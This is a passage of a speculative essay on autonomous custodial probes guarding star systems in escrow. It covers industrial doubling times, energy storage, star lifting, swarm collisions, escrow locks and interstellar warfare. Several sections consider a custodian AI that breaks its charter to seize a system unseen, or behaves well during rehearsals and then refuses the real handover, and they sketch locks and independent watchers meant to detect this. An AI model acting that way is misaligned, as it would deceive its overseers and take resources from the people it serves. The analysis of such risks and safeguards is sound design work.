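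Stone has rebuilt the model to try asteroids instead of Mercury, a swarm closer to the Sun, and different processing times. He objects that the original leaves out the work of refining material and building infrastructure, and he doubts that anyone would dismantle Mercury. He also thinks five years per batch is much too slow for industry run by advanced AI, and guesses that days or weeks would be enough. A shortage of some rare material, perhaps one needed for computers or thrusters, might then limit the speed of construction. Including refining and infrastructure would lengthen the build, while faster processing would shorten it. When he described this work he had not published the model, partly because he worried about showing that swarms are easier to build than people think, so outsiders could not check which effect is larger.

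Stone also calls the five-year processing time "essentially the doubling time", which conflicts with the original model. Under that model's assumptions, one square kilometre of collectors supplies enough power to launch material for more than 100 others each year, so the swarm grows several hundredfold during one five-year wait. Growing from one square kilometre to a complete swarm takes about 55 doublings, or one every eight months over 36 years. Cutting the processing time to one year would shorten the build to roughly a decade.

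Heat may slow the final stage. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, machines mining Mercury would use more than 10³¹ joules beyond the energy needed to lift material off the planet, mostly in the last four years. If most of that became heat at the planet, each square metre of its surface would have to shed heat more than 20 times as fast as a square metre of the Sun's surface does. Mining many small asteroids instead would spread the heat over a much larger area.

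For any seed, the build-up time comes from a short formula:

B = D × log₂( F / S )

B is the build-up time, D is the time the seed's industry takes to double, F is the final mass of machinery and S is the mass of the seed. The logarithm is the number of doublings. For a 500-tonne seed and a final mass of 10²⁰ kilograms, about a tenth of the dwarf planet Ceres, F/S is 2 × 10¹⁴. Reaching that mass takes about 48 doublings, or 48 years at one doubling a year. Made into collectors as thick as Armstrong and Sandberg's, it would catch about 0.06% of a Sun-like star's light, which is still around 12 billion times the power humanity uses today. A complete swarm of the same thickness would take 11 more doublings.

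The weight of the seed matters little here, because a 30-gram seed is 17 million times lighter than a 500-tonne one but needs only 24 more doublings. The doubling time matters far more, and estimates of it differ enormously.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate that an economy could double about once a year if machines did all the labour, and in well under two years even with construction delays. With solar power instead of fossil fuels, doubling would take nearer two years, which may be a better guide for a seed with no coal or gas. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder designs a stripped-down solar grid whose panels last one year instead of 25, and finds that it could double within weeks, although robots and chips might not keep up. Forethought's *The Industrial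 Explosion* suggests that physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. It also reports that the number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. Freitas's 1980 probe would have taken 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathered fuel slowly.

| Doubling time | Build-up from 500 tonnes | Build-up from 30 grams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 11 months | 1.4 years |
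| 1 month | 4 years | 6 years |
| 1 year | 48 years | 72 years |
| 2 years | 95 years | 143 years |
| 6 years | about 290 years | about 430 years |
| 500 years | about 24,000 years | about 36,000 years |

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Most of the estimates describe industries that already have mines, smelters and chip plants, and a seed has none of these. The difficulties Marinko describes would slow the first few doublings, so a seed might take decades to grow from 500 tonnes to 5,000 and then speed up. Towards the end, heat and scarce materials would slow it again.

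Copying errors could also spoil the build-up. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) attributes the absence of alien probes in the Solar System to "error catastrophe", in which copying mistakes accumulate until the copies stop working. On this account, builders have reason to want probes for neighbouring stars, but little reason to build ones that can copy themselves without limit.

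A custodian that stays at one star needs only about 48 generations of copying. Even if one copy in 100 passed on a new fault, about 60% of the lines of descent would still be sound at the end, and inspection could remove many of the others. Rare faults in the software that enforces the charter are more worrying. A mass of 10²⁰ kilograms is 200 trillion factories of 500 tonnes, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing that software would leave around 200 factories with no limits on what they build. Each new factory would have to check its software against a protected master copy before it starts.

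### What dormancy leaves in place

A dormant seed keeps all its capabilities. If it can build anything, it could control its star system after one build-up period, even if its charter requires it to stay dormant. The build-up would take 48 years at one doubling a year, or less than a year at one doubling a week.

If the custodian 100 light-years away started its factory without permission, people at home would not see it in time. With its industry doubling every year, it would finish in 48 years, 52 years before the light of its first move reached home. The early stages would also be faint. After 24 years, all its machinery would weigh about 8 billion tonnes, roughly as much as an asteroid two kilometres across. So a sender who chooses a seed for safety is relying on the custodian to obey, as with any other level, and a dormant custodian might use its power for itself in the same ways as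 an active one.

### What a seed keeps for the owners

A seed preserves almost everything for patient owners with no rivals. In the 100-light-year example, news of the allocation reaches the star in year 1,100 and the factory starts. By year 1,148 the owners control the system's industry, 52 years before they can arrive in person. A swarm built in advance would have saved them 48 years. If industry doubles only every six years, they arrive before it is ready and wait until about year 1,390.

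A dormant seed cannot protect its claim against a rival that starts building first. Suppose a rival's seed of the same weight lands in year 600 and starts building at once, while the custodian stays dormant as its charter requires. If each industry doubles every year once it starts building, the rival has about 1,000 times the custodian's machinery after ten years, and the custodian can never catch up by building at the same pace. The charter could let the custodian wake when it detects a rival coming, but this helps only if the custodian can finish building up before the rival arrives.

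The rival may also be there already. Centauri Dreams' *Why Fill a Galaxy with Self-Reproducing Probes?* (2022) discusses how hard it would be to find a sleeping probe even in our own Solar System. Some researchers expect such probes to be one to ten metres across, which telescopes might detect, but much smaller ones could escape any search. A custodian could not rule out a second seed asleep on another icy body, with a charter that lets it start sooner. Being hard to find also protects the custodian's own seed from attack, but newcomers would see no sign that anyone holds the star unless the seed announced itself, which would reveal its position.

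### A seed that cannot copy itself

A Centauri Dreams reader suggested that probes should copy themselves only in the home system, under supervision, and that those sent to other stars should be unable to copy themselves. The sender would have to supply all the energy and material, which the reader thought acting responsibly might require.

Sending a factory that cannot copy itself removes most of the danger of a custodial probe, but also most of its head start. A 500-tonne factory that made its own weight in collectors each year would build 500,000 tonnes in 1,000 years, or about 130 square kilometres of collectors like Armstrong and Sandberg's. Close to a Sun-like star, these would supply about 0.4 trillion watts, a fiftieth of what humanity uses now. A seed that copied itself and doubled in mass every year would pass 500,000 tonnes in a decade.

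A seed that cannot copy itself is hard to keep working for long, because a machine that can replace every one of its own parts can also make a second machine. The seed therefore has to live on a fixed stock of the parts it cannot make. With 100 tonnes of spare chips, bearings and sensors, it could use 100 kilograms a year for 1,000 years. If it disobeyed its charter and spent the whole stock on growth, it could build 2,500 tonnes of machinery at 96% closure, meaning that it makes 96% of the machinery's mass itself. Marinko counts the missing few percent against self-copying probes, but here it would limit growth even if the custodian ignored its instructions, as long as it could not work out how to make those parts itself.

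The owners would then have to bring the missing equipment with them. In the 100-light-year example, they could start the main build-up only when they arrive in year 1,200, a century later than with a copying seed. In a century, a Sun-like star gives off about one part in 100 million of the light it will ever give off.

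## Building collectors and stores in advance and holding them in escrow

A custodian that keeps only a seed hands over a factory that has not started. If its charter lets it build during the wait, it could hand over a working industry and perhaps some of the energy the star gave off in the meantime. A collector swarm alone would provide the industry but none of that energy, so the case for building early depends on what else the custodian builds.

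The sizes in the table are rough estimates for a Sun-like star.

| Works | What the owners gain | What building uses up | Can the owners undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication relay | A better chance of hearing from home | A few tonnes of material | Yes |
| Factories | The slow early years of construction | An asteroid several hundred metres wide | No, but the loss is small |
| Launchers | Probes and cargo that can leave at once | Some material, and energy for each launch | They can scrap a launcher but cannot recall a launch |
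| Collector swarm | Decades of construction | Up to half of a planet like Mercury | No |
| Energy stores | Some of the light from the wait | Anything from part of a dwarf planet to several Earth masses of gas | They can spend the store, but not restore what went into it |

A relay is worth having at every level of activity, because the arrangement fails if news of the allocation never arrives. A launcher is the least useful thing to build early, because the custodian has nothing to launch before the allocation, and a magnetic launcher that can send a probe to another star can also be used as a weapon against visitors.

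### Energy that nobody stores

Sunlight that lands on a collector either does work or turns into heat, and either way the energy eventually leaves the system as infrared radiation unless something stores it. If a complete swarm runs for 900 years without storage, the owners therefore lose as much light as they would with no swarm.

Using the energy for computing does not solve this problem. *Dyson Spheres* (2020), a review of the idea, treats computation as an ideal job for a swarm because it leaves no stored energy to deal with. That is a drawback for a custodian, because the energy would be gone and the owners would inherit the results of calculations they never asked for.

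A Sun-like star gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁷ joules in 1,000 years. The mass needed to hold that much depends on how much energy a kilogram of the store can carry:

| Store | Energy per kilogram | Mass that holds 1,000 years of sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen and oxygen, burned later | 13 megajoules | Nearly half the Sun |
| Gas lifted off Jupiter, then dropped back | 1,800 megajoules | At least three and a half Jupiters |
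| Gas lifted off the Sun, then dropped back | 190,000 megajoules | About ten Earths |
| Antimatter with an equal mass of matter | 90 billion megajoules | About a seventh of the dwarf planet Ceres |

Ordinary batteries store even less energy than hydrogen and oxygen, so chemical storage can't work at this scale. Antimatter is compact enough, and in principle it could be made and kept apart from matter without losing any energy. But nobody knows how to make or contain it in such quantities, and the full store would hold more than 50,000 times the energy needed to blow the Earth apart. A charter that allowed it would therefore arm the custodian, whatever its other rules on weapons.

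### Lifting gas off the star

Lifting gas off the star, or star lifting, looks like a more natural way to save a star's energy, since it removes fuel from the star. A swarm of mirrors focuses light on a small patch of the star's surface until the gas there moves fast enough to escape, and the custodian collects and stores it. In *Lazarus Stars*, Scoggins and Kipping (2022) used models of stellar evolution to calculate how fast a civilisation would have to lift gas to stop its star from brightening with age. For the Sun, the rate is about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, a fiftieth of the mass of Ceres. Lifting that much gas takes at least 0.03% of the Sun's output, or about 3% if lasers lift it by driving a stronger solar wind.

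A custodian can wait to lift gas from the Sun, even though the gas is excellent fuel. Each kilogram takes about 190,000 megajoules to raise and would release more than 2,000 times as much if somebody later fused its hydrogen into helium. But the gas comes from the outer layers, and the Sun burns hydrogen in its core, so gas left on the surface for 1,000 years will still be there for the owners to lift themselves.

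Lifting saves fuel during the wait only by making the star lighter, which slows the burning in its core, and the effect is tiny over 1,000 years. A custodian that spent the Sun's whole output on lifting, with no waste, would remove about three parts in 100,000 of the Sun's mass in that time. By the rule of thumb that a star's brightness rises with the fourth power of its mass, this would save about three weeks' worth of fuel. At Scoggins and Kipping's gentler rate, it would save about ten minutes' worth.

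Lifting gas from the Sun could matter over much longer waits. Scoggins and Kipping find that it would keep the Sun burning hydrogen in its core for 16 to 20 billion years instead of 10. They think far more aggressive lifting could turn a Sun-like star into a red dwarf that lasts around 50 trillion years, with the stored gas fed back in as needed. They describe storing the gas in a stable orbit as a massive hurdle.

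Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, found a much smaller gain. That simulation removes gas two and a half times as fast, yet the Sun leaves its main hydrogen-burning phase only 400 million years later than it otherwise would. The most likely reason for the difference is that Scoggins and Kipping assume a lightened star behaves like a star that was born light, although they acknowledge that its core would contain more waste from earlier burning. Harry's simulation follows the Sun's own core forward from today, so its smaller figure is safer for planning slow lifting that starts halfway through a star's life.

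Lifting is much faster at heavy stars. A star of ten solar masses emits 10,000 times as much light as the Sun, and if it is five times as wide, lifting each kilogram takes only twice as much energy. Using all that light, a custodian could remove about 1.6% of the star in 1,000 years and all of it in roughly 100,000. For a charter written for a long wait at a heavy star, lifting is the only early work that protects a large share of what the owners are due.

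At a Sun-like star, the best energy store may be the fusion fuel already in its gas giants. Harry estimates that the Solar System's gas giants contain 3.8 × 10²⁶ kilograms of hydrogen and helium in the right proportions for fusion. This fuel could release 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ joules, about 4 million years of the Sun's entire output. The figure is an upper limit, because the reactors would have to fuse helium at around 100 million degrees while floating inside Jupiter. Still, the fuel would remain there without any work by a custodian, and it holds about 4,000 times the energy of the starlight lost during a 1,000-year wait.

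### Whether energy is worth more later

Ord's point about cold computing gives patient owners a reason to leave the star's energy unused for a very long time. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, proposed that advanced civilisations might be aestivating, which means sleeping through a season that is too hot. They offered this as an explanation of why astronomers see no aliens, but it is also the fullest argument for leaving resources alone. It starts from a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961:

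E ≥ k × T × ln 2

E is the energy a computer must give up as heat to erase one bit of information, k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy, and T is the temperature of the surroundings that receive the heat. A computer can avoid most erasure by running its calculations reversibly, but it must still correct errors, and each correction erases information. If T falls by half, the same energy allows twice as many corrections.

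In space, those surroundings are the radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero and falling. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach roughly 10⁻³⁰ degrees, and the accelerating expansion will keep it from cooling further. A joule used then would support about 10³⁰ times as much computation as one used today. By this estimate, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy then, would support more computing than the whole observable universe would if converted now. Sandberg and colleagues do not expect anyone to get the full multiplier. Below about a hundred-millionth of a degree, which space will reach in around 270 billion years, quantum effects start causing errors that cold does not prevent, so that might be a sensible time to wake up.

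Sandberg and colleagues see little reason to catch the starlight in the meantime, because a star radiates away so little of its mass, but waiting would still require guards. Sleepers could wake to find latecomers in possession of their territory, so they would leave autonomous systems behind to stop anything that reduces its value, including invaders, young civilisations and any of their own people who wanted to start early. The guards would last by keeping spare copies. According to the paper, a system that adds backups slowly but steadily, at a logarithmic rate, can have a real chance of lasting indefinitely. These guards are close to custodial probes, except that they protect resources whose owner is already known.

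Two years later, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) raised a serious objection in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. They reply that the heat does not have to go into the background radiation. Erasing a bit moves a fixed amount of disorder somewhere else, they say, and today's universe is full of places to put it. For example, an engine running between a hot tank and a cold tank can power the erasing and push the disorder into the cold tank until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits this erases depends on how far the tanks were from balance, not on the temperature of the sky, so it is the same now as in a trillion years.

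They conclude that waiting for a colder universe helps only when a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference within it. They checked their summary of the original argument with Sandberg, who agreed it was fair. They concede that their model leaves out features of the real expanding universe that might undermine both sides' arguments.

The reply removes the main reason for thinking that patient owners lose nothing when a star's energy goes unused. But several parts of the original paper hold up. A computer that dumps its heat into open space today gives up something it could have had later, which Bennett and colleagues call eating the seed corn. A swarm full of computers around a star would do this. The case for taking control of matter early and the need for guards both get stronger. On their account, even cold, inert matter is useful for trapping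 background radiation and exploiting its temperature. Both papers therefore give a custodian more reason to keep others out than to build.

Neither matters much over 1,000 years. At the present rate of expansion, the background cools by about seven parts in 100 million in that time, so waiting makes each joule more valuable by at most that fraction. A Sun-like star radiates away a larger share of its lifetime light over the same period.

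### What 1,000 years of building would gain

In the 100-light-year example, the custodian holds the star from year 200 to year 1,100. With industry that doubles every year, a 500-tonne seed needs about 59 years to finish a complete swarm. The swarm could then collect for 841 years before the owners take over.

If the custodian stored all the starlight, the owners would receive 841 years' worth, about 8 parts in 100 million of what a Sun-like star emits in its lifetime. Without a store, they would receive none of it. If only a third of the light reached the store, the share Armstrong and Sandberg assume their Mercury collectors deliver, the owners would receive 280 years' worth.

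Building in advance also saves the owners the 59 years they would otherwise spend building after the allocation. Those years account for less than one part in 100 million of the star's light, but owners may care about the time itself. Someone who discounts the future by 1% a year loses about 44% of a star's value by getting it 59 years late, and would value a finished swarm far more than the energy stored during the wait. As with a seed's smaller build-up, the gain is smaller for owners who insist on being there in person and larger if industry doubles slowly.

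Both gains together give the owners of a Sun-like star at most 900 years' worth of its light, or about one part in 11 million of its lifetime output. In return they give up half of a planet like Mercury. Taking the planet apart requires relatively little energy. By Harry's figures, lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes 9 megajoules, so lifting the whole planet would take at most about two hours of the Sun's total output. The owners would have enough energy to heap the material back together, but they could not restore the layers, craters and chemical history that made it that planet, or learn anything from them.

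How much that matters depends on the future owners, who have not been chosen yet. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes two outlooks among people who write about protecting planets. Conservationists think people have duties to planets and moons and should leave them as intact as possible, while constructivists treat them as building material. A custodian that dismantles a planet settles the question in the constructivists' favor, whereas leaving it whole keeps both options open, because constructivist owners can start dismantling it as soon as they take over.

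Even slight doubt about the owners' wishes can favor leaving a planet intact. Suppose there is one chance in 100 that they would want the planet whole, and that they would then value it at one part in 100,000 of the star's lifetime light. The expected loss from dismantling it is one part in 10 million of that light, which is more than a swarm could deliver. Impatient owners might reasonably disagree, but a sender could ask them, or at least the people debating the allocation, before the custodian touches a planet. Asteroids are a better first target because the star has many and most are less distinctive.

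### A swarm that nobody can switch off

A swarm is awkward to hold in escrow because it needs constant steering. Each collector travels on its own orbit at tens of kilometres a second, and the orbits cross because they have to cover every direction around the star. Lacki (2025) calculates in *Ground to Dust* that once steering stops, the average time before a collector is hit is roughly the orbital period divided by the share of the sky that the swarm covers, adjusted by some smaller factors. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from a Sun-like star, that is about two months. Every collision throws out hundreds of fragments, each fast enough to destroy another collector, so the swarm could grind itself down in a little over two days.

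Lacki (2026) finds in *Dust to Dust* that arranging the collectors in neat belts does not delay the first collisions if small errors let neighbouring orbits meet. Keeping all the orbits clear of one another works at first, but the pull of a planet like Jupiter can tilt and stretch them enough to cross within about 150,000 years. Lacki also explains that once collision fragments shrink to about a thousandth of a millimetre, starlight blows them out of the system, so if a swarm failed, the owners would lose part of the planet it was built from.

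Mirrors that do not orbit might avoid this. Sunlight can hold up a sheet weighing about 1.5 grams per square metre against the Sun's gravity, so the sheet hovers. A full shell of such mirrors at the Earth's distance would have about half the mass of Ceres, or roughly 1/400 of half of Mercury's mass. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) shows that the simplest version is unstable, because a mirror that drifts slightly keeps drifting, and looks for shapes and arrangements that correct their own drift. Lacki adds that a mirror that tarnishes or tilts could still lose its balance.

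### What a real lock would need

Nobody seems to have published a design for an escrow lock of this kind, but the situation implies some requirements. The hard one is that the lock must bind the custodian even though the custodian builds it. The custodian could build collectors that ignore any command without the owners' digital signature, then later replace them with collectors that don't check for one.

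So at least part of the lock has to be made at home. Before launch, the sender could build the controllers that check signatures, under inspection, and seal them aboard. Each would govern a large block of the swarm. Custodians could still build a block without a controller, so a second system on site would have to detect this and be able to cut off the power. That system would need a different builder and its own telescope and repair supplies. It would be a weak check if it depended on the custodian for spare parts or software.

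The lock also must not disable steering, since a swarm that can't steer destroys itself through collisions. This rules out mirrors, or at least large numbers of them, because a custodian that can turn a mirror to avoid a collision can also turn it to burn a target. Solar panels are easier to lock because they can steer on their own power before any transmitters exist to beam energy elsewhere. To misuse the panels, the custodian would have to build the transmitters, which would take time, and the second system might see it happening.

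If the custodian is allowed some energy for repairs, someone has to measure how much it uses. All the energy it uses eventually leaves as heat, so a watcher with an infrared telescope could compare that heat with the allowance. A swarm of panels also warms up when nobody uses it, so the watcher would have to look more for heat in the wrong places than at the total. People at home could run the same check, but 100 years late.

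Handing over means installing the owners' keys in the controllers and then erasing the custodian's, without interrupting the steering. After the probe's first report reaches home in year 300, the sender could rehearse this by ordering the custodian to give a small block of collectors to a test owner. The order would arrive in year 400 and the result would be back in year 500, leaving time for two more rehearsals before the debate ends in year 1,000. Rehearsals would reveal faulty equipment and misunderstood instructions, but not a custodian that behaves well until the real handover.

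For those reasons inert stores are easier to hold in escrow than machines. A custodian could refine an asteroid into metal ingots and park them in orbit, or leave the gas giants untouched. A thief would have to build a good deal of other equipment before making much use of either, and that delay would protect the eventual owners even if the lock failed.

### Building less

A charter does not have to choose between a bare seed and a finished swarm. Since the industry grows by doubling, a small part of a swarm contains most of the work, and the seed's build-up formula shrinks to:

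years left to build = D × log₂( 1 / s )

D is again the doubling time, and s is the share of the star's light that the custodian may collect. The table assumes a D of one year and collectors at Mercury's distance with the same mass per square metre as Armstrong and Sandberg's. The last column uses Lacki's figures for a swarm around a smaller star, where collectors move at about the same speed.

| Share of starlight allowed | Material needed | Years left to build after the allocation | Time for an unsteered swarm to destroy itself |
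|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | Half of Mercury | 0 | 6 hours |
| 1% | Most of the asteroid belt | 7 | 4 weeks |
| 0.1% | A fifth of Ceres | 10 | 8 months |
| One ten-millionth | An asteroid about 25 kilometres wide | 23 | 7,000 years |

A cap of one ten-millionth gives up 23 of the 59 years but avoids nearly all the other drawbacks for the owners. The swarm still supplies about 2 million times the power humanity uses now, and it would probably survive a 1,000-year wait without steering. The cap doesn't save a meaningful amount of starlight, but little could be saved at a Sun-like star anyway.

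*How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) argues for using no more than one-eighth of the Solar System's material and leaving the rest as wilderness. The limit applies to the system as a whole, not to each object. One-eighth of the asteroid belt alone, which Harry puts at 2 × 10²¹ kilograms, would make a swarm that catches about 0.15% of the Sun's light and leaves nine or ten doublings for the owners. A rule against using the planets at all would be stricter and easier for a distant observer to check.

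The custodian could also build only factories and the collectors needed to run them. Twenty doublings would turn a 500-tonne seed into about 500 million tonnes of machinery and use up an asteroid about 700 metres wide. The owners would then need 39 more doublings instead of 59, and would skip the slow early ones. Factories do not collide when the power goes off, but they do age, so the custodian would have to keep some of them working to replace the rest.

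Each of these options cuts the time the custodian would need to control the system by as much as it cuts the owners' time. A custodian that broke its charter would need 39 years instead of 59 if the factories were already built, and 23 years if a ten-millionth of a swarm were already in place.

A sender with many probes could instead let the custodian build in one system in 1,000 and keep the probes in the others dormant. At the density of stars near the Sun, 1,000 stars fill a sphere about 40 light-years in radius, so cargo from a built system at the centre would take up to 80 years to reach the others at half the speed of light. If industry doubles every year, a local seed would finish building before the cargo arrived, but if it doubles every six years, deliveries of chips and factory equipment would save the other owners a great deal of time.

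The built system would also test the lock while risking one planet instead of 1,000. If the custodian refused to hand over the system, the direct loss would be a thousandth of the total, and the sender would know before relying on the same design elsewhere. But the custodian would then have a complete swarm within 40 light-years of most of the dormant seeds, and enough power to reach all of them.

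## Arming a probe to repel rivals

A dormant seed cannot stop a rival that lands and starts building, and a collector swarm gives the rival more to take. A charter can let the custodian respond in ways that range from watching without intervening to attacking another star.

| Response | What the custodian needs | Effect on the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Watch and report | Telescopes and a transmitter | None, unless somebody acts on the report |
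| Warn | A transmitter aimed at the incoming craft | A chance to turn away |
| Disperse and hide | Several seeds on separate bodies | Has to find them all to finish the custodian off |
| Deflect incoming objects | Tracking telescopes, lasers and a large power supply | Its projectiles or ships miss |
| Disable machines that land | A search of the whole system, and machines to send | Loses its foothold |
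| Strike the rival's base | Beams or projectiles with interstellar range | Suffers damage at another star |

Watching for rivals takes few resources. An array of small telescopes spread over 60,000 kilometres could in principle make out a one-kilometre object ten light-years away, though the other star's glare would hide faint machinery. A report of a takeover would reach home too late to bring help, but the people deciding the allocation can still use it as evidence and refuse to recognise the takeover.

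A warning works only if the arriving craft can act on it. A seed that carries its own braking fuel could skip the burn and fly past the star, if its builders gave it that option. A warning also reveals the transmitter's location to the rival, so a careful custodian would keep the transmitter far from its own seed. Hiding protects the custodian but not the star, though it leaves a witness to what happens there.

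Deflecting a projectile hurts nobody, but the same push on a ship with people aboard could kill them, since a ship that misses the star may have nowhere else to stop. Disabling landed machines at least confines the damage to the system the custodian holds. A strike on the rival's base would spread it further. For the first few centuries, a human rival's base would probably be in the Solar System, among the sender, many bystanders and most of the people who may turn out to own the star.

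### Millidge's case for the defender

Whether any of this would work depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in interstellar war. The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the fullest argument for the defender in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). He imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years apart, each home to a civilisation that uses the energy of its whole galaxy and has nothing left to invent. He assumes only known physics and warns that he is not a physicist. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours retold the argument for a wider audience in a 2026 video.

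Lasers are the most frightening weapon in this war because they strike at the speed of light, so no sign that a beam has been fired can reach the target before the beam does. Millidge pictures swarms all over Andromeda firing at one point with 10³⁵ watts, the output of about 250 million Suns. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 2 × 10³² joules, so the beam would need about two milliseconds. Millidge's figure of 10 microseconds and Wiblin's of a few microseconds are both too short by a factor of at least 100, but the error doesn't undermine the argument.

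Aiming is harder than Millidge allows. A beam spreads as it travels:

r ≈ 1.22 × λ × L / A

Here r is the radius of the spot, λ is the wavelength, L is the distance and A is the width of the transmitter. Millidge suggests transmitters thousands of kilometres wide and spots of a few hundred kilometres. With infrared light at a wavelength of one micrometre, a transmitter 3,000 kilometres wide would make a spot about 10 million kilometres in radius at Andromeda's distance. A spot 300 kilometres in radius needs a transmitter nearly 100 million kilometres wide. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, identifies this mistake but gives a required width at least 1,000 times too large. Even if 10³⁵ watts were spread uniformly over the larger spot, the Earth would last only a little over an hour.

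Distance protects the defender because the attacker has to aim using old information. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can predict where stars and planets will be, but habitats that change course at random every few thousand years could be almost anywhere, and a beam wide enough to cover all the possibilities would be too weak to do much damage.

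Projectiles at close to light speed can hit moving targets because they carry sensors and steer as they approach. But they travel slower than light, so the defender may see them coming. Millidge and Wiblin both give up to 250,000 years of warning for a launch at 90% of light speed, though the figure works out to about 278,000. Instead of destroying a projectile, the defender can blind it and push it slightly off course, because space is so empty that it will then almost certainly hit nothing.

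The critique objects that the push takes a lot of energy, and estimates 10²⁰ joules to deflect a million-tonne projectile from one light-hour away. It allows 4,000 seconds for the push, which is the projectile's flight time over that distance. But a defender who first sees the projectile there has only 400 seconds before impact, and a beam fired at once takes nearly half that time to reach it. The push would have to be about 20 times as hard. Even so, it would take about 1/60,000 of the energy the attacker used for the launch, so the objection supports Millidge.

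Invasion fleets do worst because they have to stop at their target. They must carry braking fuel all the way, and in Millidge's scenario their exhaust points at the defenders for thousands of years, which makes surprise difficult. When they arrive, they face an enemy whose industry is already there. Millidge thinks fleets would be useful only late in a war, when small self-copying probes could slip through a damaged defence and multiply among the wreckage.

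He concludes that a prepared defender needs far fewer resources than its attacker, and that conquest would consume more than it gained. War might still break out if the attacker hated the defender for its own sake, or caught a young civilisation before it had spread out. He advises defenders to keep moving, hide spare industry, watch for intruders, deflect projectiles, hunt down replicators and keep the means to strike back, which covers most of the responses in the table. Wiblin takes the result to mean that whoever grabs a galaxy first will probably keep it, which makes the first few million years of settlement decisive.

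### Numbers, stealth and new physics

An attacker could send more projectiles than a defender can stop. In Millidge's own plan of attack, projectiles arrive in timed waves from many directions and split into smaller ones near their targets. His defender copes because it has as many resources as its attacker. According to the critique, this reasoning is circular because two sides that start out equal will tend to end in stalemate, whereas real opponents will probably be unequal.

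A lone custodian is about as outmatched as a defender can be. An attacker with a complete swarm could send some 200 million 35-tonne probes to the custodian's star using the energy the swarm collects in an hour.

Rivals may also be hard to detect. Millidge concedes that a projectile can run cold and dark and radiate its heat away from the target, though he expects the defender's sensors to detect it anyway. Small seeds may not produce the bright exhaust of an invasion fleet. Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-tonne craft, which brakes a 30-gram seed from half the speed of light, would shine with about 70 gigawatts if it braked for a year and all the energy of its exhaust turned into light. From a quarter of a light-year away, that would be at or beyond the limit of today's best telescopes. Other craft might brake without rockets by dragging a magnetic field through the thin gas between the stars,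 which also gives off light, but over a longer time.

Defenders have trouble hiding too. According to the critique, scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as crowded ones that use the same energy. A dormant seed can hide because it does almost nothing, but loses that protection when it starts to build.

The last worry is undiscovered physics. Millidge says his analysis can't be relied on if anything can travel faster than light, and it seems bold to assume that a civilisation millions of years ahead would still fight with beams, bullets and ships. Over 1,000 years, ordinary obsolescence is the likelier problem. A custodian that left in year 0 might meet a rival that left in year 800 and was designed with 800 more years of research. The sender can radio new designs to the custodian, and they will arrive before any rival launched at the same time. But the custodian can use them only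 if it can authenticate them and has a working factory.

### Why one probe is a weaker defender

Millidge's result depends on great distance and on a defender that has already spread out. Between neighbouring solar systems, he says, the defender has only a small advantage. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg also thinks the balance changes with scale. War in Earth orbit is very dangerous because everything is close and fast. People spread across the solar system are safer, because a missile to Mars takes months and its target can move. Once travel between stars becomes easy, each system is within reach again. War may become impractical at the scale of a galaxy, though he calls this very unclear, and at the largest scales the expansion of the universe pulls the sides apart.

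For a transmitter 1,000 kilometres wide and ten light-years away, the beam formula gives a spot only about 115 kilometres in radius. The attacker's information would be 20 years old when the beam lands, instead of 5 million years old. A complete swarm of collectors around a Sun-like star could blow the Earth apart in about six days. A custodian's swarm would be an easy target, since its collectors have to stay near the star.

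Small forces may also favour the attacker for a more general reason. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks, and in both cases growing investment by the two sides helped the attacker at first and the defender later. On land, a few guards cannot cover a long border, but a large army can. A single seed has no guards to cover the very long border of a star system. Neither model covers space, so this is an analogy.

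If attack and defence are closely balanced between neighbouring stars, arming could also take a lot of resources. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model of two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because they then arm heavily and still fight large wars. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short.

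The custodian most needs industry already running at the star. Suppose it has built 500 million tonnes of factories when a rival lands a 500-tonne seed. The custodian outweighs the rival a million to one, and keeps that lead if both grow at the same rate. It doesn't have to find the rival immediately. If its search detects only installations above 500,000 tonnes, it will still outweigh the rival a thousand to one when it finds it, even if its own industry hasn't grown. With that lead it may not need purpose-built weapons, since mining machines can take a factory apart.

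### Warning time against build-up time

A custodian that has built nothing has to build after it sees the rival coming. If a rival leaves from a distance L at speed v, the light of its launch arrives after L/c and the rival arrives after L/v. The warning time is the difference:

W = L × (1/v − 1/c)

With L in light-years and v as a fraction of light speed, W comes out in years. A sleeping seed is ready in time only if W is at least as long as its build-up time, B, so the rival must start from at least this far away:

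L = B / (1/v − 1/c)

Forty years is a reasonable value for B. A 500-tonne seed whose industry doubles every year needs about 36 years to build a swarm that catches one ten-millionth of the star's light, and the telescopes and lasers would take a few more years. The table gives the shortest safe distance in light-years.

| Build-up time | Rival at 0.1c | 0.5c | 0.9c | 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
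| 1 year (industry doubles every nine days) | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 20 years (500 million tonnes of factories already built) | 2 | 20 | 180 | 1,980 |
| 40 years (industry doubles every year) | 4 | 40 | 360 | 3,960 |
| 240 years (industry doubles every six years) | 27 | 240 | 2,160 | 23,760 |

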